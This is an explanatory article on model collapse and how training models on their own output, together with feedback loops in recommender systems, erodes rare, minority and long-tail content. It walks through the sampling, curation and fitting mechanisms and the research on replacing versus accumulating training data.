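# Model collapse and the loss of minority and long-tail content in recommender systems and public knowledge

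## What does it mean for a model to lose rare content?

Model collapse is the degradation that occurs when developers train successive AI models on material that earlier models produced. Rare content, such as unusual phrasings, obscure facts, minor genres and opinions that few people write down, tends to disappear first. A related process occurs in recommender systems, the software that chooses which songs, films, posts or products each user sees. A recommender learns from users' past choices, and its earlier suggestions shaped many of those choices. Both processes are feedback loops, in which a system's output shapes the data for its next round of training. Both can push uncommon material out of circulation, but they do so in different ways, and the damage is harder to repair in one than in the other.

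Suppose a listener who has never heard a ghazal, a genre of sung poetry popular in South Asia, asks a chatbot for the world's great musicians. Kruspe (2025), in *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT and Mixtral for similar "Top 100" lists and found a strong preference for Western music, so the answer is unlikely to include a ghazal singer. Asking a music generator for a ghazal by name may not help much. Solak, Grötschla and colleagues (2025), in *Bias beyond Borders*, gave four commercial music generators lyrics and style descriptions modelled on real artists from 79 countries. The ghazals produced by one generator, Suno, were closer to real pop music than to real ghazals.

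A streaming service still has the recordings, but if few users have played them, the recommender has little evidence for suggesting them to anyone else. Few people then hear them, so the recommender gains little new evidence.

Lopsided training data would be enough to produce the chatbot's list or the pop-flavoured ghazal in a single round, without model collapse. With feedback loops, each round could also make the next one worse.

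### Distributions, tails and generations

A language model is a learned probability distribution over text. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to every possible next token after any sequence of tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, write as P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … for an answer a to a question q. If the four tokens of a singer's name have probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the name comes out in about 4% of answers, but only if the program draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Many programs favour the most likely token, and a program that always picks it will never print the name if another name has a more likely beginning.

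The head of a distribution is the few items that occur often, and the tail, or long tail, is the many items that each occur rarely. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) gives a formal definition, due to the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, in which each class of data is a mixture of subpopulations, and the data are long-tailed if the frequencies of these subpopulations follow something like a power law. Under Zipf's law, the usual example, the tenth most common item occurs a tenth as often as the most common one, and the hundredth occurs a hundredth as often. In a catalogue of 10,000 songs that followed this law exactly, the top hundred would get 53% of all plays, and the other 9,900, though each rarely played, would together get the remaining 47%.

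Synthetic data are training data that a model, rather than people, produced. A generation is one round of training a model and using it to produce data for the next model. If an idea appears in one sentence in a million, a model may write a million sentences without including it, and the next model then has no examples to learn it from.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in a 2023 preprint. The version published in *Nature*, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024), divides the process into two stages. In early collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, it settles on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with far less variety.

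Other researchers soon used "model collapse" to mean different things. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any rise in average error, error that grows without limit, shrinking variance, and the disappearance of the tail. Whether a result counts as collapse can depend on the definition. In one case they describe, a model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because error had risen, while another team looked at the same graph and concluded that collapse had been avoided because error had stopped rising.

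To detect the loss of rare content, we have to distinguish population risk, the expected error over all real data, from tail risk, the expected error on the improbable part alone. Suppose the tail makes up 1% of the data, and a new model's error doubles from 4 to 8 on the tail but falls from 2.00 to 1.96 on the rest. The average error stays at 2.02, so a developer who watches only the average won't notice that the model has become worse on rare content.

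### How a recommender hands out exposure

A recommender is trained on its interaction log, the record of who clicked, played or bought what, and learns to score items for each user. ItemKNN, an old and simple method, scores a song by its similarity to songs the user has already played. Two songs count as similar when the same people tend to play both. The service then shows the user the songs with the highest scores, perhaps ten of them. Exposure, meaning how often users see an item, therefore depends on rank, and the song in eleventh place gets none, however close its score. A ghazal with three listeners in the log is similar to few other songs, so it seldom reaches a fourth person's top ten.

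Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Oh, Behave!*, simulated what happens when this process repeats. They started from the logs of about 12,000 users of the music site Last.fm, covering some 100,000 tracks. In each round, an algorithm recommended ten new tracks to every user, a simulated user accepted one, and the researchers added that choice to the log and retrained the algorithm. After 100 rounds with a neural method called NeuMF, the share of recommended tracks from users' own countries was about 40% below the share in their original listening. With another method, ItemKNN, the share hardly changed. Real users do not accept something from every list, as the simulated users did, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the contrast between methods suggests that repeated retraining does not necessarily reduce the share of local music. Every track stayed in the catalogue throughout,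 so local music lost exposure under NeuMF but was never removed.

### Three kinds of loss, and how to tell them apart

People who complain that AI is erasing rare content can mean three different things. A model may no longer hold the content, so no prompt will produce it. It may hold the content but rarely produce it. Or the content may exist in a catalogue, an archive or a model's parameters, but no system shows it to anyone. Strictly speaking, early model collapse is the loss of content that a model could once represent. Knowledge collapse is a narrowing of what people reach and use, and it can occur while every model still holds everything. Developers have to find fresh data for a model that lacks the content, but a different prompt or further training may be enough for a model that holds the content and rarely produces it. A song that no system shows to listeners needs a different ranking.

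A wrong answer can mean that a model lacks a fact or that it holds the fact but fails to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, devised a test that separates the two cases, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model holds a fact by giving it the original passage up to the answer and having it continue, or by ending the same passage with a question. The model counted as holding the fact if it succeeded on either task in more than half of the attempts. They then tested whether the model could produce the fact unaided by dropping the passage and asking four plain questions, two in each direction, such as where a certain band played its first gig and which band played its first gig at a certain club. The model had to pass all four.

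The smallest model tested, with one billion parameters, lacked 85% of the facts, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95 to 98% of them. Rare facts, those from the least-visited fifth of the pages, were only slightly less likely to be stored. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of them, against 99.5% of facts from the most-visited fifth. The gap was much larger when the model had to produce the facts it had stored. Without reasoning first, it could produce 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning raised the figure by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

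Much of the knowledge that large recent models seem to have lost is knowledge they still encode but don't produce when a user asks. The evidence for this is strong for facts in Wikipedia but weaker for anything else, because a fact with its own place in an encyclopedia is already fairly prominent. A performance tradition that nobody has written up is much further out in the long tail.

Repeated sampling also does not establish whether a model has lost rare content. Gekhman and colleagues put about 1,700 questions to three smaller open models and drew 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. An auditor who finds no trace of a subject in a thousand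 answers could therefore be wrong to conclude that the model has lost it.

Genres and viewpoints have no single right answer to check, so one test is to ask a neutral question many times, record the share of answers that contain the rare item, and then ask again with a cue. *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* (2025) reports a similar comparison. With no information about the user, 91.3% of the films that Google's Gemma 3 12B model suggested were Western; for a user described only as "a Japanese", the figure fell to 22%. The model could therefore suggest plenty of non-Western films but rarely did so by default. The Suno ghazals are harder to classify. The request already contained the cue and the music still drifted towards pop, which could mean that the model never learned the genre properly or that the prompt failed to bring it out. Suno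 is a closed product, so outsiders cannot inspect the model to find out which.

To show that a model lost content rather than never had it, researchers have to run the same test on successive generations of the model and find the content in an earlier generation but not in a later one.

Lost exposure is easier to test for, at least for whoever has the data. A search for the exact title shows whether the song is still there, and the service's records show how often it appeared on users' screens. The log of plays is not enough, because it shows zero plays both for a song that a thousand people saw and skipped and for a song that no one saw. To find out whether people would play an unseen song, the service can show it to a random sample of users and count how many do.

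### Rare in the data, minority in society

Minority content, in the statistical sense, is content that is rare in the data, and it need not come from a small group of people. *Missing Melodies* (2024), an analysis of the datasets that music researchers use, found more than 6,000 hours of European music and 28 hours of African music, though Africa has about twice Europe's population. South Asian music made up roughly 5% of the collection, though the region has about a quarter of the world's people. The ghazal belongs to the tail of such a dataset, though it is far from marginal in musical life. How often something occurs in training data depends on how many people care about it, but also on who records, digitises and publishes, and in which language. A small group that writes a great deal, such as programmers, can produce content that is common in the data.

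The two senses overlap. Shumailov and colleagues point out that low-probability events are "often relevant to marginalized groups", and *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports an argument that speakers of languages with little digital text may be affected by collapse earlier and more severely than others. This is an inference from how rarely these groups appear in the data. To confirm it, researchers would have to label content by group and measure what each group loses.

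Much of the tail is rubbish that nobody misses, such as typing errors, spam, false statements and mislabelled photographs. But a model's probabilities do not separate the rubbish from content that is merely unusual. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2021) showed this with two standard collections of small images. The researchers arranged the data so that a fifth of the images were atypical and another fifth had random labels, then tracked the probability that an image classifier gave to each image's label during training. By the end, the probabilities for both groups had fallen into the same low range. When the researchers added flipped and cropped copies of the images to the training data, the classifier learned the atypical images, while the probabilities for the mislabelled ones stayed near the bottom for most of the training.

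A data filter that discards whatever a model rates as improbable will discard ghazals along with typing errors. A critic who counts every shrinkage of the tail as a cultural loss makes the opposite mistake, because some of what disappears is error. With images, the experimenters knew which labels were wrong because they had scrambled them. Opinions come with no such record, so someone has to judge which rare claims are errors and which are dissent.

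### Measuring variety

Research on these losses often uses two measures of concentration. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when all items have equal shares, to nearly 1, when one item has the entire share. It is the average difference between the shares of any two items, divided by twice the average share. The effective number, which ecologists call Hill–Shannon diversity, is the number of equally common items that would have the same entropy as the observed mixture. For shares p₁, p₂ and so on, it equals exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

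Ten equally common ideas have a Gini coefficient of 0 and an effective number of 10. If one idea instead gets 91% of all mentions and the other nine get 1% each, the sum in the exponent is about 0.50, so the effective number falls to about 1.65, and the Gini coefficient rises to 0.81. All ten ideas are still present, but a reader who picks texts at random will find less variety than if there were just two equally common ideas.

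If five of the rare ideas now vanish and the dominant one absorbs their share, the effective number drops to 1.25. The change in the Gini coefficient depends on whether the missing ideas are counted. It rises to 0.88 over the original ten, with zeros for the missing five, but falls to 0.76 over the five survivors, which suggests a more equal distribution. A study that computes it only for items that still occur can therefore report an improvement while rare ideas are disappearing. Neither the effective number nor the Gini coefficient shows which ideas vanished.

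Whether variety has fallen also depends on whose variety one measures. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, sorted the findings of 144 articles by level and treated diversity for the individual user, the single item and the whole system as separate outcomes. These outcomes can move in opposite directions. For example, if ten listeners listen to only one genre, each a different one, every listener has an effective number of 1 and the group has 10. If a recommender then leads all ten to divide their time equally among the same five of those genres, each listener's number rises to 5, the group's falls to 5, and the other five genres each lose their only listener.

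## How does training on a model's own output remove rare content?

When a model learns from text that an earlier model wrote, rare content can disappear because of chance, sampling settings that favour likely words, errors in what the model learns, and people's choices about which outputs to keep. All four can act in the same generation. More data mainly reduces the loss due to chance.

### Chance

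Suppose a corpus holds a million documents and five of them express an unusual view. A model learns the share of every view exactly and writes a million new documents, which replace the old ones. On average, five of the new documents will express the view, but the actual number could be three, eight or zero. For a view with k documents out of n, the probability of zero is (1 − k/n)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−k) for any large n. That is 37% for a view with one document, 14% for two and 0.7% for five. Because this probability depends almost entirely on k, a view with a single document is about as likely to disappear from a corpus of a billion documents as from one of a thousand. A larger corpus lowers the risk only if it contains more documents that express the view.

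Once the number of documents expressing a view reaches zero, it stays there. Over ten generations of resampling, 84% of the views that began with one document disappear by chance, as do 42% of those that began with five. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the number of generations before a word vanishes is roughly proportional to its count in the original corpus. A word with a thousand occurrences should therefore last about a hundred times as long as a word with ten.

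This process removes rare views by chance, with no bias against them. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) shows that, for a model that learns only how often each word occurs, the process is identical to the Wright–Fisher model, which geneticists use to describe drift, the spread or loss of gene variants by luck in a finite population. Each variant's expected share in the next generation equals its present share. If a thousand views have one document each, about 370 of them vanish in the first round, and the other 630 have about 1.6 documents each on average.

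Variety falls all the same. Pick two documents at random, putting the first back before drawing the second. The probability that they express different views is H = 1 − Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of view i. After resampling, a share p still has the expected value p, but it varies around that value with a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so the expected value of its square is p² + p(1 − p)/n. Summing over all views, the expected sum of squares rises from Σpᵢ² to Σpᵢ² + (1 − Σpᵢ²)/n, and therefore

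expected H in the next generation = (1 − 1/n) × H.

With a million documents, H takes about 690,000 generations to halve. Chance removes many of the rarest views within a few generations, but would take an enormous number to change the balance among the common ones. In a large corpus, chance can therefore cause early collapse, but late collapse within any realistic time must have another cause.

Replacing only part of the corpus in each round slows drift, but Riis proved that a view with k of n documents still eventually dies out with probability 1 − k/n, the same as when the whole corpus is replaced. The proof assumes that every document can eventually be replaced. If developers permanently keep the original human documents in the training data, a view that disappears from the generated documents can return.

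Riis also ran the loop on the fiction of Arthur Conan Doyle and on texts by Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. After 12 generations of full replacement, 41% to 47% of the original vocabulary survived, but only 17% to 21% of the distinct three-word sequences did. A sequence survives only if all its words survive and the model generates them in the same order again. Once a sequence is lost, the model falls back on a shorter context that many other sentences share, so distinctive prose becomes generic before its words disappear. Drift also removed errors, as variant spellings that Riis planted in the Austen corpus declined along with the rare but correct words.

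In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained trigram models on samples of 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Le counted the rare words, defined as those outside the 1,000 most frequent, in each generation's training text. After 12 generations, 20% of the rare words in the first Darwin sample remained, and 18% of those in the Melville sample. Le then left out the model and redrew words at random from the previous generation's word counts. This gave the same two figures with no fitted parameters, so chance accounts for nearly all the loss in a trigram model. The finding may not apply to other kinds of model, because a trigram model stores only counts and samples exactly in proportion to them.

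### Settings that favour likely words

Programs that favour likely tokens often do so by raising each probability to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature, and then rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature of 0.5 squares them before rescaling.

Suppose 90% of documents take one view and 10% take another. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares these shares and rescales them to 98.8% and 1.2%. The next model learns the new shares, and sampling from it in the same way gives 99.985% and 0.015%. In a corpus of a million documents, the minority view falls from 100,000 documents to about 12,200 and then to about 150. A third round leaves an expected 0.02 documents, so the view will almost certainly be gone. Random sampling alone would have left it at around 100,000 documents throughout. A bigger corpus helps little,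 because the low temperature reduces the expected share itself.

Sampling at a low temperature makes rare content less frequent in a model's output but doesn't delete it from the model, so a user could get it back by raising the temperature. However, a new model trained only on that output may never learn the content that the first model rarely produced.

The example treats a view as a single choice, but real programs apply the temperature to every token. Lowering the temperature therefore favours the most common wording, which may not express the most common view. If 60% of documents take one view and open with ten equally common words, while the other 40% take another view and all open with the same different word, squaring the probabilities of the opening words and rescaling them to total 100% gives the minority view 82% of the output.

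Top-p sampling, another common setting, removes the tail instead of thinning it. The program ranks the possible next tokens, keeps the smallest group at the top whose probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. If four options have probabilities of 60%, 26%, 9% and 5%, and p is 0.9, the top three add up to 95%, so the fourth is discarded and the remaining shares rescale to 63.2%, 27.4% and 9.5%. In the next generation, the top two add up to more than 90%, so the third is discarded too. No more options are lost after that, because neither of the remaining two reaches 90% alone.

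Beam search extends several candidate texts in parallel, keeps only the few most probable at each step, and outputs the most probable one at the end. Because it involves no random draw, it produces the same text every time for a given prompt. A view to which the model assigns a 10% probability therefore never appears for that prompt if a competing view has more probable wording.

### Errors of fit

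A model may also fail to learn the tail in the first place, however much data it has. Shumailov and colleagues give two reasons. The model may be too simple to represent the data, or the training procedure may produce a poor solution. Their example of a model that is too simple is a single bell curve fitted to data with two clusters.

In a hypothetical music collection, 95% of songs last around four minutes and 5% are live performances of around 14 minutes, with a standard deviation of one minute within each group. A model that fits a single bell curve to all the song lengths will have a mean of 4.5 minutes and a standard deviation of 2.4. Songs longer than 12 minutes, almost all of them live performances, make up 4.9% of the original collection but only about 0.1% of the songs the model generates. Nearly 15% of the generated songs last between seven and 11 minutes, a range that contains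 about 0.1% of the original ones. This damage happens in the first generation. Without sampling noise, later generations would add no more, because a second bell curve can fit the first one's output perfectly.

Some language models fail in a similar way to the bell curve, although they are far more flexible. Continuous diffusion language models start from random noise and refine it step by step into numerical codes, which are then converted into words. *GRAFT* (2026) traces the loss of rare words in these models to the component that refines the noise. This component is trained in a way that leads it to predict an average of the codes of all plausible words, and a common word pulls this average towards itself. Among 4,036 places where a rare word belonged, the model lost 7% of the rare words in the tenth where the strongest competing word was least probable, and 92% in the tenth where it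 was most probable. No sampling setting brought the words back. The finding does not apply directly to ordinary language models, which give each token its own probability and so do not average words in this way.

Le found a cruder error in a small transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) that wrote text letter by letter. The model misspelled most rare words in its first generation. By the sixth generation, the share of rare words still present had dropped to 4% of its starting value, far lower than for the trigram models after twice as many generations.

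### What people choose to keep

People rarely publish everything a model produces. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and the public dataset JourneyDB contains only those that users chose to enlarge. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when the next model is trained on outputs that people chose in this way.

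In one analysis, the model produces K candidates, and a person picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where the reward r measures how much people like that candidate. As K grows large, one round of choosing and retraining multiplies the probability of each output by e^r and rescales. If two styles start out equally common and one has a reward one point higher, its share rises to 73% after one round, 88% after two and 99.3% after five. In the long run, only the outputs with the highest reward remain. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their relative shares, so some variety can survive among them.

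Curation favours whatever people like, which can include a rare style, whereas temperature favours what is already common. Rare content suffers under curation when few of the people choosing like it. Ferbach and colleagues assume that everyone shares one reward, but *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) lets tastes differ. With no outside data, the loop still converged on the outputs with the highest value of e^(utility) averaged over people. The exponential gives strong preferences extra weight, so a style that a few people adore can beat one that most people mildly like.

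Zhao and colleagues draw a new variation in taste for each candidate, but real people have consistent tastes. To see how much this matters, suppose 70% of users always pick style A if it is on offer and 30% always pick style B. If the program shows two pictures at a time, a user who prefers B often sees two As and has to pick one. Starting from equal shares, A rises to 60%, 70% and 78% of the output in the first three rounds and eventually takes over completely. If the program shows four pictures, B settles at about 12% of the output, well below the 30% of users who prefer it. In general, B remains only if the fraction of users who prefer it, multiplied by the number of pictures shown, exceeds 1. With four pictures, a style therefore disappears if less than a quarter of users prefer it.

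To test the theory, Ferbach and colleagues used an image generator trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round the generator made 50,000 images, and simulated choices selected 2,500 of them for retraining. When the choices favoured planes, the other nine classes almost disappeared within ten rounds. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports the same shift towards planes. Ferbach and colleagues then rewarded any picture that an image classifier could label confidently, whatever its class. The class shares still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. They stayed roughly equal only when the retraining data also included real photographs. A classifier made the choices in place of people throughout, so the experiments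 demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure how strongly real users' choices narrow a model.

The effect also depends on who chooses which content is kept. Ferbach and colleagues point to Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a set of image ratings whose makers say the raters lacked diversity and came mostly from Western, educated and rich countries. A model trained on those ratings selected the images for LAION-Aesthetics, a much larger dataset, so the tastes of a small group influenced its contents.

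Automatic filters can also select against rare words. Le retrained OPT-125m, Meta's language model with 125 million parameters, on its own output for ten generations. When each generation kept only the half of its samples that the model rated most likely, 5% of the rare words survived, compared with 57% when it kept a random half. The same filter made hardly any difference to the trigram models, whose ratings differ less between sentences.

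In *Learning by Surprise*, Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues (2024) likewise found that training on the documents a model finds least surprising makes collapse worse. They measured collapse as a rise in the Gini coefficient of the model's next-token probabilities. Training on the most surprising documents reduced the damage. When Le similarly favoured sentences with rare words, more of the words survived, but the trigram models became worse at predicting human text. The two results are compatible because the pools of training text differed. Gambetta and colleagues chose from a pool that included human documents, where a surprising text may be a good one on an unusual subject. Le's pool contained only model output, where many rare words appeared in garbled sentences.

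### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

The experiments that made model collapse famous combined several of these causes. Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a Meta language model that was small by the standards of the time. They trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then gave it each block of 64 tokens from the training set and had it write the next 64. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, on which they trained the next model, and they repeated the process up to generation 9. They started every generation from Meta's original model and ran the whole sequence five times.

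The experiments measured performance by perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 34 means the model predicts as well, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 34 tokens, so lower is better. Meta's model scored 115 before any training on Wikipedia and 34 after training on the real articles. Later generations, trained without any original data, scored 20 to 28 points worse than that, but still much better than the model's original 115. In a second set of runs, each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data, and performance declined only slightly. These runs also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the retained data may not explain the whole difference.

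These figures are averages, so they do not show whether the models did worse on rare content specifically. The text the models generated is better evidence. Shumailov and colleagues used the model trained on real articles to score text from later generations. More and more of that text was highly probable under the first model, which is consistent with a shrinking tail. At the same time, a new tail appeared, containing text the first model would almost never have produced. For example, given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Errors were replacing genuine rare content, but someone who measured only how much improbable text the models wrote could have concluded that the tail was growing.

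Shumailov and colleagues generated their text with beam search, keeping five candidates at each step. This setting suppresses unlikely text even in a single generation, so it may account for part of the narrowing. To check whether repetitive output was the cause, they repeated the experiment with a penalty on repeated phrases, and perplexity roughly doubled from that of the original runs. The penalty pushed the models towards less likely continuations, and the next models were trained on those. The paper supports its claim that rare content disappears first mainly with mathematical arguments and experiments on simpler models.

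### How a missing tail limits what more data can do

Developers can see the harm from a missing tail in scaling laws, the regular patterns by which a model's error falls as its training data grow. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) worked out in *A Tale of Tails* how these patterns change when the data come from another model.

An idealised learner that memorises its training data answers correctly about an item only if that item occurred in the data, so its error is the total probability of the items it has not seen. If the i-th most common item in the world has a probability proportional to 1/i^β, the error after T real samples is proportional to T^(−(1 − 1/β)). When β is 2, this is 1/√T, so a hundred times as much data reduces the error to a tenth.

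Now suppose the data come from a model that produces only the k most common items. The learner never sees the other items, so its error cannot fall below their total probability, which is proportional to k^(−(β − 1)). Ignoring constant factors, if β = 2 and k = 1,000, the error stops falling at about one in 1,000. The learner reaches this limit after k^β samples, in this case one million, and more synthetic samples do not help. With 100 million real samples, its error would have fallen to one in 10,000.

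Training on a model's own output can remove the tail even if nobody cuts it deliberately. The T₀ real samples used to train a generator contain only about the T₀^(1/β) most common items, so with a million samples and an exponent β of 2, its output stops at around rank 1,000. Even an unlimited amount of that output is only roughly as useful for training as the original million samples. Each further generation of models adds another error term of the same size. If a low sampling temperature thins the tail instead of cutting it, the error continues to fall as samples are added, but much more slowly. At a temperature of 0.5, β doubles from 2 to 4, and reaching an error of one in a thousand takes about a trillion samples instead of a million.

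In this idealised setting, all of the remaining error lies in the tail, so a flattening error curve means tail loss. This may not hold for real models. Dohmatob and colleagues trained Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Wikipedia text and then on its own versions of that text. Its average error followed the predicted pattern, but an average doesn't show whether the error was in the tail.

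Their arithmetic experiment shows the loss of the tail directly. A small transformer learned to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. For random pairs, the answer is 1 about 61% of the time and 10 only about 0.6% of the time, so large divisors form the tail. The model learned new divisors in bursts as the data grew when it was trained on correct examples, but it never learned some of the rarer ones when it was trained on another model's answers.

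### Counting rare words and facts

In November 2026, Le made the same kind of direct measurement on a language model. Le repeated the setup of Shumailov and colleagues with the same model and a similar Wikipedia text, but sampled at temperature 1 without truncation and did not prompt the model with human text, so any loss came from chance and errors of fit. Over ten generations without fresh data, perplexity on human text rose from 47 to 102, and 59% of the rare words remained in the training text.

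Chance alone would have left only 33%. The difference probably arose because each generation started again from Meta's original model, which had learned many rare words from a much larger body of text and could reintroduce them. One weakness of the count is that it includes rare words even if they appear in nonsensical sentences.

Le therefore also tested how well the models predicted rare words in real text, using abstracts of research papers on language technology from 2023 to 2026, written after OPT-125m's original training. In each generation, 30% of the training data came from people and the rest from the previous model. Compared with a model trained entirely on human-written abstracts, the later generations typically gave rare words a probability about 38% lower, and frequent words about 19% lower. When each generation started from its predecessor's weights instead of Meta's, the shortfall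 for rare words grew to about 56% and was still increasing at the end. OPT-125m is much smaller than current commercial models, so these percentages are not forecasts for them.

Le ran a similar test on facts, using 2,000 invented people, each living in one of 50 cities. The 200 most prominent people appeared hundreds of times in the training text, and the 1,000 least prominent about once each. When 30% of each generation's training text was newly written from the true facts, the later models named the right city for 19% of the people, compared with 55% for models trained only on fresh text. Accuracy for the 200 prominent people barely declined, so nearly all of the loss must have been among the other 1,800, for whom the models were right about 10% of the time instead of about 50%.

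## When does fresh human data prevent the loss?

When training a new model, developers can either replace the earlier data with the previous model's output (replacement) or add that output to all the earlier data (accumulation). Most of the experiments that made model collapse famous used replacement. Under accumulation, the human documents stay in the pool, but their share of it shrinks. Accumulation is good at keeping a model's average error from growing with each generation, but it protects rare content less reliably, because a view can stay in the pool and still become much rarer.

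### What accumulation does to average error

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing training data with accumulating it, using small language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters. They trained the first model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the existing training data or was added to it, and the researchers trained the next model from scratch. The average error on real test stories rose over the generations when data was replaced, but when data accumulated, the error stayed level or fell at sampling temperatures of both 1.0 and 0.3.

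Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might have explained the difference. To test this, the researchers grew the training set at the same pace using only synthetic stories. The error still rose, though more slowly, so more data alone was not enough. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories collection, so even the "real" data in this experiment came from models and probably had a thinner tail than human writing.

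Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, where a model learns to predict a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. If the first model's error is E, then

error of the n-th model under replacement = n × E

error of the n-th model under accumulation = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

The sum in the second line never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error has grown by a factor of 10 under replacement and 1.55 under accumulation. The data added in round i makes up 1/i of the pool, and because the error is squared, the effect of that data's noise shrinks to 1/i².

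### The dispute over realistic conditions

Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the accumulation study, used such results to argue that the popular fear of collapse is exaggerated. The most alarming of the eight definitions they found are a catastrophic rise in average error and an error that grows without limit. They argue that the experiments showing these outcomes mostly assume that developers delete all earlier data after each round. In practice, developers' datasets have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for the third, and synthetic text accumulates alongside human text.

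They also point out that two harms in the best-known mathematical example have different causes. When researchers repeatedly fit a bell curve to samples from the previous one, the error grows without limit because the curve's centre drifts away from the true average. The tail disappears because the curve also narrows, so a developer could stop the error from growing and still lose the tail.

They therefore expect no catastrophic rise in average error, but they write that real tail data "will be lost, but how many and how quickly is unclear". To their knowledge, nobody had yet connected the definitions of collapse that concern variety to whether new data replaces old data or is added to it.

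Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reported a less reassuring result in *Strong Model Collapse*. They also analysed linear regression, but asked whether ever larger datasets keep improving a model when a fixed share p of the data is synthetic. The synthetic data add a term to the error, and when data are plentiful this term is roughly p² times the mismatch between the synthetic and the real data. Adding more data in the same proportions cannot remove this term, so the only remedies are to reduce p towards zero or to obtain better synthetic data.

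"Strong Model Collapse" finds that even 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse, where collapse means a changed scaling law in which the error levels off at a floor. By the paper's formula, the floor with a 1% synthetic share is one ten-thousandth as high as with purely synthetic data, and with a 10% share it is one hundredth as high. A developer may never notice a floor that low. It matters most to someone who hopes to reduce the error by several more orders of magnitude.

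The two theorems therefore don't contradict each other. Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that error does not grow without limit over the generations, while *Strong Model Collapse* shows that it may stop falling as the dataset grows. The first theorem assumes that more data per round makes every model better, which also improves the synthetic data, whereas the second assumes a fixed mismatch between synthetic and real data. Web pages written by older chatbots fit the second assumption better, since they do not improve when a developer collects more of them. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that accumulation can produce a worse final model than real data alone.

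### Average error and the tail

We can learn little about rare content from the accumulation theorem, because every round reuses the original inputs and the models generate only the labels, so an unusual input can never go missing. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments with images are more informative. They trained image generators on CelebA, a dataset of 200,000 photographs of faces. Under replacement, the generators ended up producing essentially a single face. Under accumulation, the error rose much more slowly and the faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but the generators no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories.

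Two illustrative calculations help explain when rare content survives. Both use invented numbers and assume that models learn the share of every view exactly.

Suppose a pool begins with a million human documents, and each model generates a million more by sampling without bias at a temperature of 1. If each new batch replaces the pool, chance would reduce the variety measure H by one part in a million per generation. If the batches accumulate instead, the round that brings the pool to k million documents reduces H by only 1/k² as much. Relative to one round of replacement, the losses from all future rounds add up to 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, or about 0.64, so even endless accumulation loses less variety than a single replacement. Replacement also soon removes most views that began with a single document. Under accumulation, none of these views can disappear, because the human document stays,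 and after ten rounds 95% of them have gained at least one new document.

In the second illustration, the models generate text at a temperature of 0.5, and 10% of the human documents express a minority view. Only 1.2% of the first model's documents express it, which reduces its share of the combined pool to 5.6%. The next model is trained on that pool, and only 0.35% of its documents express the view. By the time the pool contains ten equal rounds, including the human one, the share is about 1.2%. Nobody has deleted any documents, and the number expressing the minority view has risen from 100,000 to about 120,000, but the pool now contains ten million. A model trained on this pool would express the view in 1.2% of its output at a temperature of 1, and in about 0.015% at 0.5.

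Under replacement with the same settings, the view would have disappeared by the third round, so accumulation helps a great deal. Accumulation keeps the view in the pool, but the view's share keeps shrinking as long as the pool grows. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves a similar general result. In a closed loop with a low temperature, one output eventually dominates the dataset and the probabilities of all the others approach zero.

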